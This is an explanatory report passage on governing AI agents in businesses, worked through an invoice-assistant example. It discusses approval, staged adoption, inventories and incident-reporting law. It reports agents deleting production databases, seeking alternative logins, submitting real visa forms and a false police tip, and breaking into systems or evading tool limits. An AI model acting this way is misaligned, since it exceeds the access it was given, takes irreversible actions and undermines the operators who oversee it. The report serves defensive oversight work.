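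More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover the data. It did so by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but not one made through its API, the interface for software. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to API deletions.

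The delay lets people cancel an otherwise irreversible action, but only if they notice it in time. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed and the undo period is over. A company that relies on delayed deletion needs alerts that reach someone at the weekend, or a longer delay.

The damage in the latest case appears to be permanent. In October 2026 an AI agent deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition, according to Landymore's (2026) *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the agent had access to the production server. The broadcaster postponed the premiere of the show, *The Challenge*, and the production reportedly lost hundreds of days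 of work, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*. If these reports are right, the production had no way to reverse the deletion, and a copy that the agent could not reach would have limited the damage to a delay.

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data security, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many agents were running. 188 cases could be a serious problem among 10,000 agents or a rare one among ten million. Companies also hide some failures, and journalists rarely report on an agent that works.

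Incident records can also be out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports significant data loss but does not mention the recovery. Counting permanent losses from such entries would give too high a figure.

### Who is responsible

The PocketOS dispute shows that knowing most of what caused a harm may not settle who has to answer for it. Crane blamed Cursor for an agent that broke its own safety rules, and Railway for allowing a deletion without confirmation. Crane also said Railway did not let customers limit what a token could do. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that its website did not make the right choice obvious. PocketOS itself had left the token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

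PocketOS still had to help its customers, whoever was to blame. A supplier whose prices leaked would complain to the invoice company, not the model's maker. The company can decide in advance who leads the response and who can authorise a shutdown, and it can specify in its contracts which losses a vendor will cover. The six agencies recommend clearly assigning responsibility for errors and defining legal accountability in the organisation's policies.

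Investigators need records from before the accident to establish what happened. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession, but a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. Railway's copy of the command is better evidence because it shows exactly what the agent requested.

Many companies would struggle to produce such records. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily produce a complete account of what a specific agent had done over the previous 30 days. In the 2026 Kiteworks survey, 74% could not log which version of a model had produced a given output.

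Tracing an error becomes harder when several agents share a task. The agencies describe a payment that goes wrong after one agent plans it, another retrieves the data and a third carries it out. Each keeps its own log, and each may have done what the previous one asked. Recording the same reference number at every step would let an investigator follow the payment through all three logs, though it would not explain why a model made a particular choice.

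### What human approval can do

Requiring human approval before an action lets a person see the action and stop it, however fast the agent is, because the agent has to wait. This suits actions that are rare, harmful if wrong and hard to undo. The six agencies give deleting critical records and resetting a system as examples. They say the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

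For the invoice assistant, the company might divide the actions like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Filing an invoice in a folder | Yes, easily | Spot checks afterwards |
| Paying a known supplier the contract price | Sometimes, if the supplier returns the money | Automatic checks, a daily limit and a delay before release |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Approval after a call to a known number |
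| Emailing contract prices to an outsider | No | Approval of each email, or a complete block |

In a survey described by The Paypers, 53% of companies said they let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but require human review for higher-risk ones. Another 24% said they keep a human in the loop for most tasks, and 13% reported using fully autonomous agents.

Approval works less well as the number of requests grows. With 50,000 invoices a year, a clerk would have to approve about 200 payments every working day. At two minutes each, this would take six hours and 40 minutes, nearly a full-time job. At 15 seconds each, it would take 50 minutes, but the clerk would barely have time to compare the amount with the contract, let alone check the bank details.

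After reviewing many correct payments, the clerk also comes to expect the next one to be correct. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a clerk who approves all of them without reading makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. These odds help explain the skipped reviews that a manager described to Thurner and colleagues.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were students in a laboratory with no company money at stake, but a clerk who approves an assistant's payments faces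 the same temptations.

An assistant that has been hijacked or has made an error may report that the bank details match when they don't. The approval screen should therefore show the account number from the contract next to the one on the payment, and an ordinary program should fetch both. The clerk can then compare them without relying on the assistant.

The company can also ask for fewer approvals. Suppose an ordinary program releases the 95% of payments that match a purchase order and go to an account already on file, within a daily limit. Instead of spending 30 seconds on each of 200 payments a day, the clerk could spend ten minutes on each of the remaining ten in the same total time. No person would review the other 95%, so this is safer only if the program's checks are better than a tired clerk's glance.

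The company could test whether approval works by planting false payment requests that no bank would carry out. A clerk who stops 30 of 50 catches an estimated 60% of such errors, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. The clerk's approval rate is much less informative, because a high rate may mean either that the assistant works well or that the clerk isn't reading the requests.

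Another option is to have a second agent review the first. The six agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. A second agent does not get bored, but the same trick may fool both agents if they use the same model and read the same malicious invoice.

### When the model changes

Tests of an agent apply to the model that was running at the time. When the vendor replaces that model, the agent may behave differently even if its name, instructions and permissions stay the same. Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, lists this among the problems that technology leaders expect in 2027. The six agencies recommend evaluating agents under changed conditions, including changes to their models and tools.

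A new model needs retesting even if its average score is better. Suppose the old model misread 20 of 10,000 test invoices and the new one misreads ten. If the old model got dates wrong and each error cost $10 to correct, its 20 errors cost $200. If the new model confuses decimal points with commas and each error costs $500, its ten errors cost $5,000. The company has to check which invoices the new model misreads, as well as how many.

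An accuracy test can also miss a change in how the agent reacts to obstacles. The old model might have stopped and asked for help when a login failed, while the new one might look for another login, as the agent at PocketOS did. The company would notice this only if its tests included a failed login. Since an agent's steps can vary between runs, the company should run important tests several times.

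Updates affect monitoring and approval too. If the new model uses its tools in a different order, alarms based on the old model's behaviour may go off constantly, or fail to go off when there is a real problem. The clerks may also be paying less attention after six months of correct payments from the old model, just when the new one needs closer checking.

The company can ask the vendor to keep the assistant on a fixed version until the company has tested the next one, and to keep the old version available in case the new one fails. But staying on an old version indefinitely is also risky, because vendors eventually retire old models and newer ones tend to resist prompt injection better. If a full retest takes two weeks and the model changes every two months, the company will be testing for almost a quarter of the year. Automatically running a stored set of invoices, attacks and failed logins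 would shorten this considerably.

Some existing safeguards still work after an update. A payment limit in the bank's software applies whichever model requests the payment, and a backup that the assistant cannot reach remains available. The company should repeat the shutdown test, though, because a new version may start helper agents that the old one never used.

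## Adopting agents in stages and reporting failures openly

A company can adopt the invoice assistant in stages instead of banning it or handing it the whole job at once. The company starts the assistant on a low-risk task and widens its access only as far as the evidence justifies. To do this well, the company has to know which agents it already has and hear about failures, including those at other organisations.

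### What six cyber agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies, sorts the risks of agents into five classes:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs, or from letting someone else use its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from mistakes in the setup, such as adding an outside component without checking its permissions.
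- Behaviour risks come from how an agent pursues its goal. An agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates, because updates require restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent may invent an answer when the system is overloaded, and the next may accept it as true.
- Accountability risks come from opaque decisions and scattered records, which make it hard to tell which component caused an error.

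The classes overlap. The agencies list the deletion of the firewall logs as a behaviour risk, but the agent could delete them only because the organisation had given it broad write access, which is a privilege risk. The classes therefore work better as a checklist than as a way of counting risks.

The guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also says to deploy them incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. The invoice assistant should never pay anyone if low-risk tasks are the limit, but it might eventually do so if they are a starting point. The second reading fits the rest of the guidance better, since much of it explains how to control high-impact actions. But the guidance also says organisations should put resilience, reversibility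 and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

Putting reversibility first can cost money. If the invoice company holds every payment for two days so that a clerk can cancel it, it may lose early-payment discounts worth, say, $10,000 a year. The agencies would have the company accept some loss like this but don't say how much. If the hold would let the company cancel a fraudulent $3 million payment, preventing one such payment about every 300 years would cover the lost discounts.

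Considering simpler solutions first, as the agencies suggest, can also save more work than it seems to. Suppose 40 of the company's suppliers each send an invoice every working day, or about 10,000 a year between them. If they agreed to send one statement a month instead, they would send only 480 a year. The company would have almost a fifth fewer invoices to check overall and no new software to secure.

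In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) more clearly treated low-risk tasks as a starting point. It published its advice three days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The Directorate encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their cyber defence, beginning with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

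Cyber defence is an awkward place to start, though, because security logs often contain sensitive data such as passwords and staff names, and an agent that cuts a computer off from the network can stop someone's work. A security team could still follow both pieces of advice by first letting an agent sort copies of alerts that contain no passwords. The team might later let the agent recommend a response, and after that isolate a single laptop, which an administrator can reconnect in minutes.

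### The invoice assistant in four stages

The invoice company could let the assistant read, then draft, then act with a clerk's approval, and finally act alone within a spending limit. Before each stage, the company would decide what evidence would justify moving to the next stage and what event would return the assistant to an earlier one. The thresholds in the table are invented, and a company would set its own based on how much it can afford to lose.

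| Stage | What the assistant may do | Evidence needed to go further | Event that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Compare invoices with contracts and report to a clerk | It flags all 300 false invoices that the company plants among real ones | It tries to open a file, account or website outside its task, and the company switches it off |
| Draft only | Also write replies and payment requests, which a clerk sends or enters | A second reader checks 1,000 drafts and finds no price addressed to the wrong supplier | A draft contains another supplier's prices |
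| Act with approval | Send an email or release a payment after a clerk approves it | Clerks stop at least 95 of 100 planted false requests, and a shutdown drill cancels every queued payment | A payment reaches the wrong account |
| Act alone within a limit | Pay up to $500 per invoice and $5,000 a day, to accounts already on file | To keep this permission, it passes a sample check every six months | A payment matches no purchase order, or the vendor changes the model |

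Contract prices are confidential, so a company that strictly follows the six agencies' advice would start with invoices for goods with published prices.

A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test includes more planted invoices. An assistant that misses 1% of false invoices would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score is fairly good evidence that the true miss rate is below 1%. With 50 planted invoices, an assistant that misses almost 6% would get a perfect score just as often.

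By the same reasoning, if 1,000 drafts contain no leaked prices, the leak rate is probably below 0.3%. An assistant that writes 5,000 emails a year could still leak prices in up to 15 of them, and nobody can recall an email. The company may therefore decide to keep emails containing prices at the approval stage permanently, even if it lets the assistant pay small invoices alone.

Whether an error sends the assistant back to an earlier stage should depend more on the kind of error than on the number of errors. An assistant that misreads 0.2% of 50,000 invoices a year makes about two such mistakes a week. If every one sent it back, it would never get past the first stage. An attempt to use an account that nobody gave it is much rarer and more worrying, even if it does no damage.

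The spending limit should account for how long a fault could go unnoticed. If the assistant starts making incorrect payments on Friday evening and nobody checks until Monday afternoon, it can spend four days' limits, or $20,000 in total.

A good record takes a long time to build. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, the company would need about 30,000 payments in a row without a serious error, which is about seven months of invoices. If the vendor replaces the model after four months, the company has to start counting again. The last stage should therefore rely mainly on the limit in the payment software.

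Anthropic has given a public example of moving back a stage. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these." Anthropic had already set similar conditions for its staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that reassigned teams had to meet security exit criteria before returning to their previous roles. However, Anthropic was testing its own models, and it decides for itself whether it has met its conditions.

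A buyer would want companies to publish their error rates at each stage, and when they moved an agent back to an earlier one, to judge whether stages prevent harm in ordinary businesses. The Bank of England's survey doesn't show whether the few financial firms with highly autonomous agents increased that autonomy gradually, or what went wrong in the process.

### Problems with staged adoption

A low-risk trial may reveal little about high-risk use. At the reading stage, the company can learn how well the assistant reads but not what it does when a payment fails, because it can't make payments. The six agencies add that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, and that many existing tests are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

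Supporters of staging can reply that each stage adds only one or two new powers, so most of what the company has learned still applies. The company can also test the next stage on a copy of the payment software that moves no money.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one such rehearsal that went wrong. Anthropic was testing a model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. If the invoice company's test copy crashed, the assistant might likewise look for the real payment software, so it should have no login for that software and no network connection to it.

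Even with good rehearsals, a low-risk trial gives better grounds for stopping than for going on. If an assistant can't match invoices to contracts, the company shouldn't let it make payments, but even an assistant that matches them perfectly may be easy to hijack. If other companies' reports would reveal more about the next stage than the trial has, the company may do best to keep the assistant at its current stage until those reports appear.

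Trials also tend to expand without anyone deciding to expand them. A manager asks for one exception, or an update adds a function. If the company raised the assistant's $500 limit by 20% each month to avoid delays, the limit would be almost $4,500 after a year, even though no single increase would have seemed important.

The guidance recommends regular audits of changes in an agent's privileges, and controls that prevent an agent from modifying its own privileges or moving by itself from low-risk tasks to riskier ones. These measures don't stop a manager from approving too much. The company could make each permission expire after six months, so that the assistant drops back a stage unless someone renews the permission. That person should not be the one whose budget benefits from the savings.

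This is harder for small firms, which may have nobody to do the work. The Directorate's July advice is also meant for small and medium businesses. Its eight measures include continuous monitoring and regular red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a firm with ten employees is unlikely to do either.

Supervision costs don't fall in proportion to the number of invoices. The assistant in the earlier example saved $170,000 a year by doing the reading, comparing and drafting for 50,000 invoices. At the same rate, a firm with 2,000 invoices would save $6,800. If preparing the tests, reviewing the results and running the drills took 150 hours a year at $60 an hour, supervision would cost $9,000, more than the firm would save.

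A small firm could reduce this cost by stopping at the draft stage, where it needs no shutdown drill for payments. It could also buy an assistant whose vendor runs the tests and publishes the results, or share a set of planted invoices with similar firms. If none of these lowers the cost enough, the firm is better off with conventional software or a clerk, and a staged adoption plan should allow for that result.

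### Finding the agents already in use

People who want AI agents "in the open" may mean that the security team should know about them or that the company should tell outsiders when the agents fail, and a company can do either without the other.

A company needs an inventory of its agents. The entry for the invoice assistant might give its owner, its task, the accounts it can use, its current stage and the date its permissions expire. The six agencies recommend periodically comparing the inventory with the agents that are running, because it will soon be out of date if nobody updates it.

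Small companies need inventories too. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) reports an average of 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees at small companies. At that rate, a firm of 50 people would have about 21. The figure comes from Reco, which sells software for finding such tools, and it covers all AI tools, not just agents.

A security team can find some unapproved AI tools by itself, but it will miss others unless employees report them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. Employees who expect punishment have little reason to come forward, so a company could offer an amnesty, a limited period in which they can report unapproved tools without being disciplined. Udinmwen's figure suggests that many companies have unapproved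 tools in use, but it doesn't show that an amnesty would reveal them.

Employees are more likely to cooperate if they benefit from reporting a tool. If the security team blocks every tool that people report, the next amnesty will probably fail. The team could instead promise a decision within two weeks, approve the harmless tools and offer replacements for the others. It should cut some access immediately, such as an agent's full access to a clerk's mailbox, while still protecting the clerk from punishment. An amnesty also doesn't cancel the company's duties to other people. If the clerk gave a chatbot suppliers' personal data, the company may have to tell the suppliers or a regulator.

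The company can estimate how many tools it has still missed by comparing two lists, much as ecologists estimate fish populations. Suppose employees report 120 tools during the amnesty, a scan of programs connected to company accounts finds 80, and 60 appear on both lists. Employees reported 60 of the 80 tools in the scan, or 75%. If they also reported 75% of all the tools, there are 120 / 0.75 = 160. The two lists contain 140 different tools, so about 20 are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because a chatbot on a private phone is unlikely to appear on either list.

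### What disclosure teaches and what it costs

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

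One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It submitted a tip through a page about an unsolved murder, beginning, "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

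Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying things, signing in, opening accounts, typing in personal details and making destructive submissions, but they did not forbid it to send in forms generally. A company that writes a list of forbidden actions for its invoice assistant can easily leave a similar gap. It should also check what "read only" access allows, because an assistant that can browse the web may be able to submit forms, and can leak a price by including it in the address of a page it visits.

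The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Most of the delay was therefore in detection.

Slow detection mattered in the visa case too. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the model submitted one application in May and the other 19 in August. If Anthropic had noticed the May application, it might have prevented the rest.

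Other companies can use these cases with little effort. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), most of them involved a model that could not finish its task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The six agencies want agents to ask a human when they are uncertain. The invoice company can test for this by making a contract unavailable and seeing whether the assistant asks a clerk or tries to get the contract another way. According to the summary, Anthropic thinks that stating the target, the permitted actions and the network limits more clearly might have prevented some failures. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also uses other defences.

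Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories. The classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

Sharing records with outsiders can also reveal failures that a company has missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

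Disclosure can spread lessons quickly. Eleven days after Hugging Face announced its break-in, the Cloud Security Alliance published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which gave security leaders a playbook and checklist based on the incident.

Most of the drawbacks of disclosure fall on the company that discloses. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to other security teams. The Hugging Face break-in has already led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to ABC News. A company that searches hard for failures and publishes what it finds can also seem less safe than one that never searches. Anthropic's report drew criticism from the police, while a company with the same failures and poorer monitoring would have had nothing to report.

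Details can help attackers as well. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail than usual for the same reason. The invoice company could give an affected supplier the full facts and publish only the general pattern.

Silence about failures also does harm, particularly to the people affected. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had got into the Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

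### Who has to report an incident

Most of the new reporting rules apply to companies that develop the most capable models. Fischer and Presta describe the state and European laws in the table, and Aydogan describes the White House's demand.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
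| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| White House task force, October 2026 | Security incidents involving their models | Immediately |

The definitions are narrow. Fischer and Presta say no case of an AI agent breaking out has clearly met the definitions in the state laws. The EU's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property, so it may not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office anyway, and the office judged the report insufficient.

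*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that the White House acted after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. The White House task force said reporting was mandatory, but its statement specified no penalties, according to Aydogan. The task force has since put a defence official in charge of designing the reporting process.

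A week later, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. It might be a control incident if the invoice assistant renewed a subscription against company policy, but not if a fake invoice hijacked the assistant, because an attacker would have given the instruction.

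The guidance also covers near misses and sets up channels for reporting them to the three agencies, according to Hoefer. Near misses are useful to report because they are more common than accidents and usually less embarrassing. If 20 companies each reported that an assistant had tried to use a login it found in an old email, other companies could remove such logins before a similar attempt succeeded.

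A company that only uses an agent falls outside the duties in the table, but it may still have to report a failure under older laws or its own contracts. The GDPR, for example, requires companies to notify the regulator of many breaches of personal data, whether an agent or a person caused them. Steel prices are not personal data, so whether the company must tell the supplier about a leak would probably depend on their contract.

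Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a reporting system covering only the leading developers would miss many failures in ordinary businesses. By early 2026, people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many of them for finance and business operations. Matias and Zhang also cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. In May, the US standards agency NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

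Until those responsibilities are clearer, the invoice company can define them in its own contracts. The vendor could agree to report failures of the same model at other customers, and the company could agree to tell suppliers within a day if the assistant exposes their data. A supplier needs to know quickly if a competitor has seen its prices, even if the company can't yet explain how it happened.
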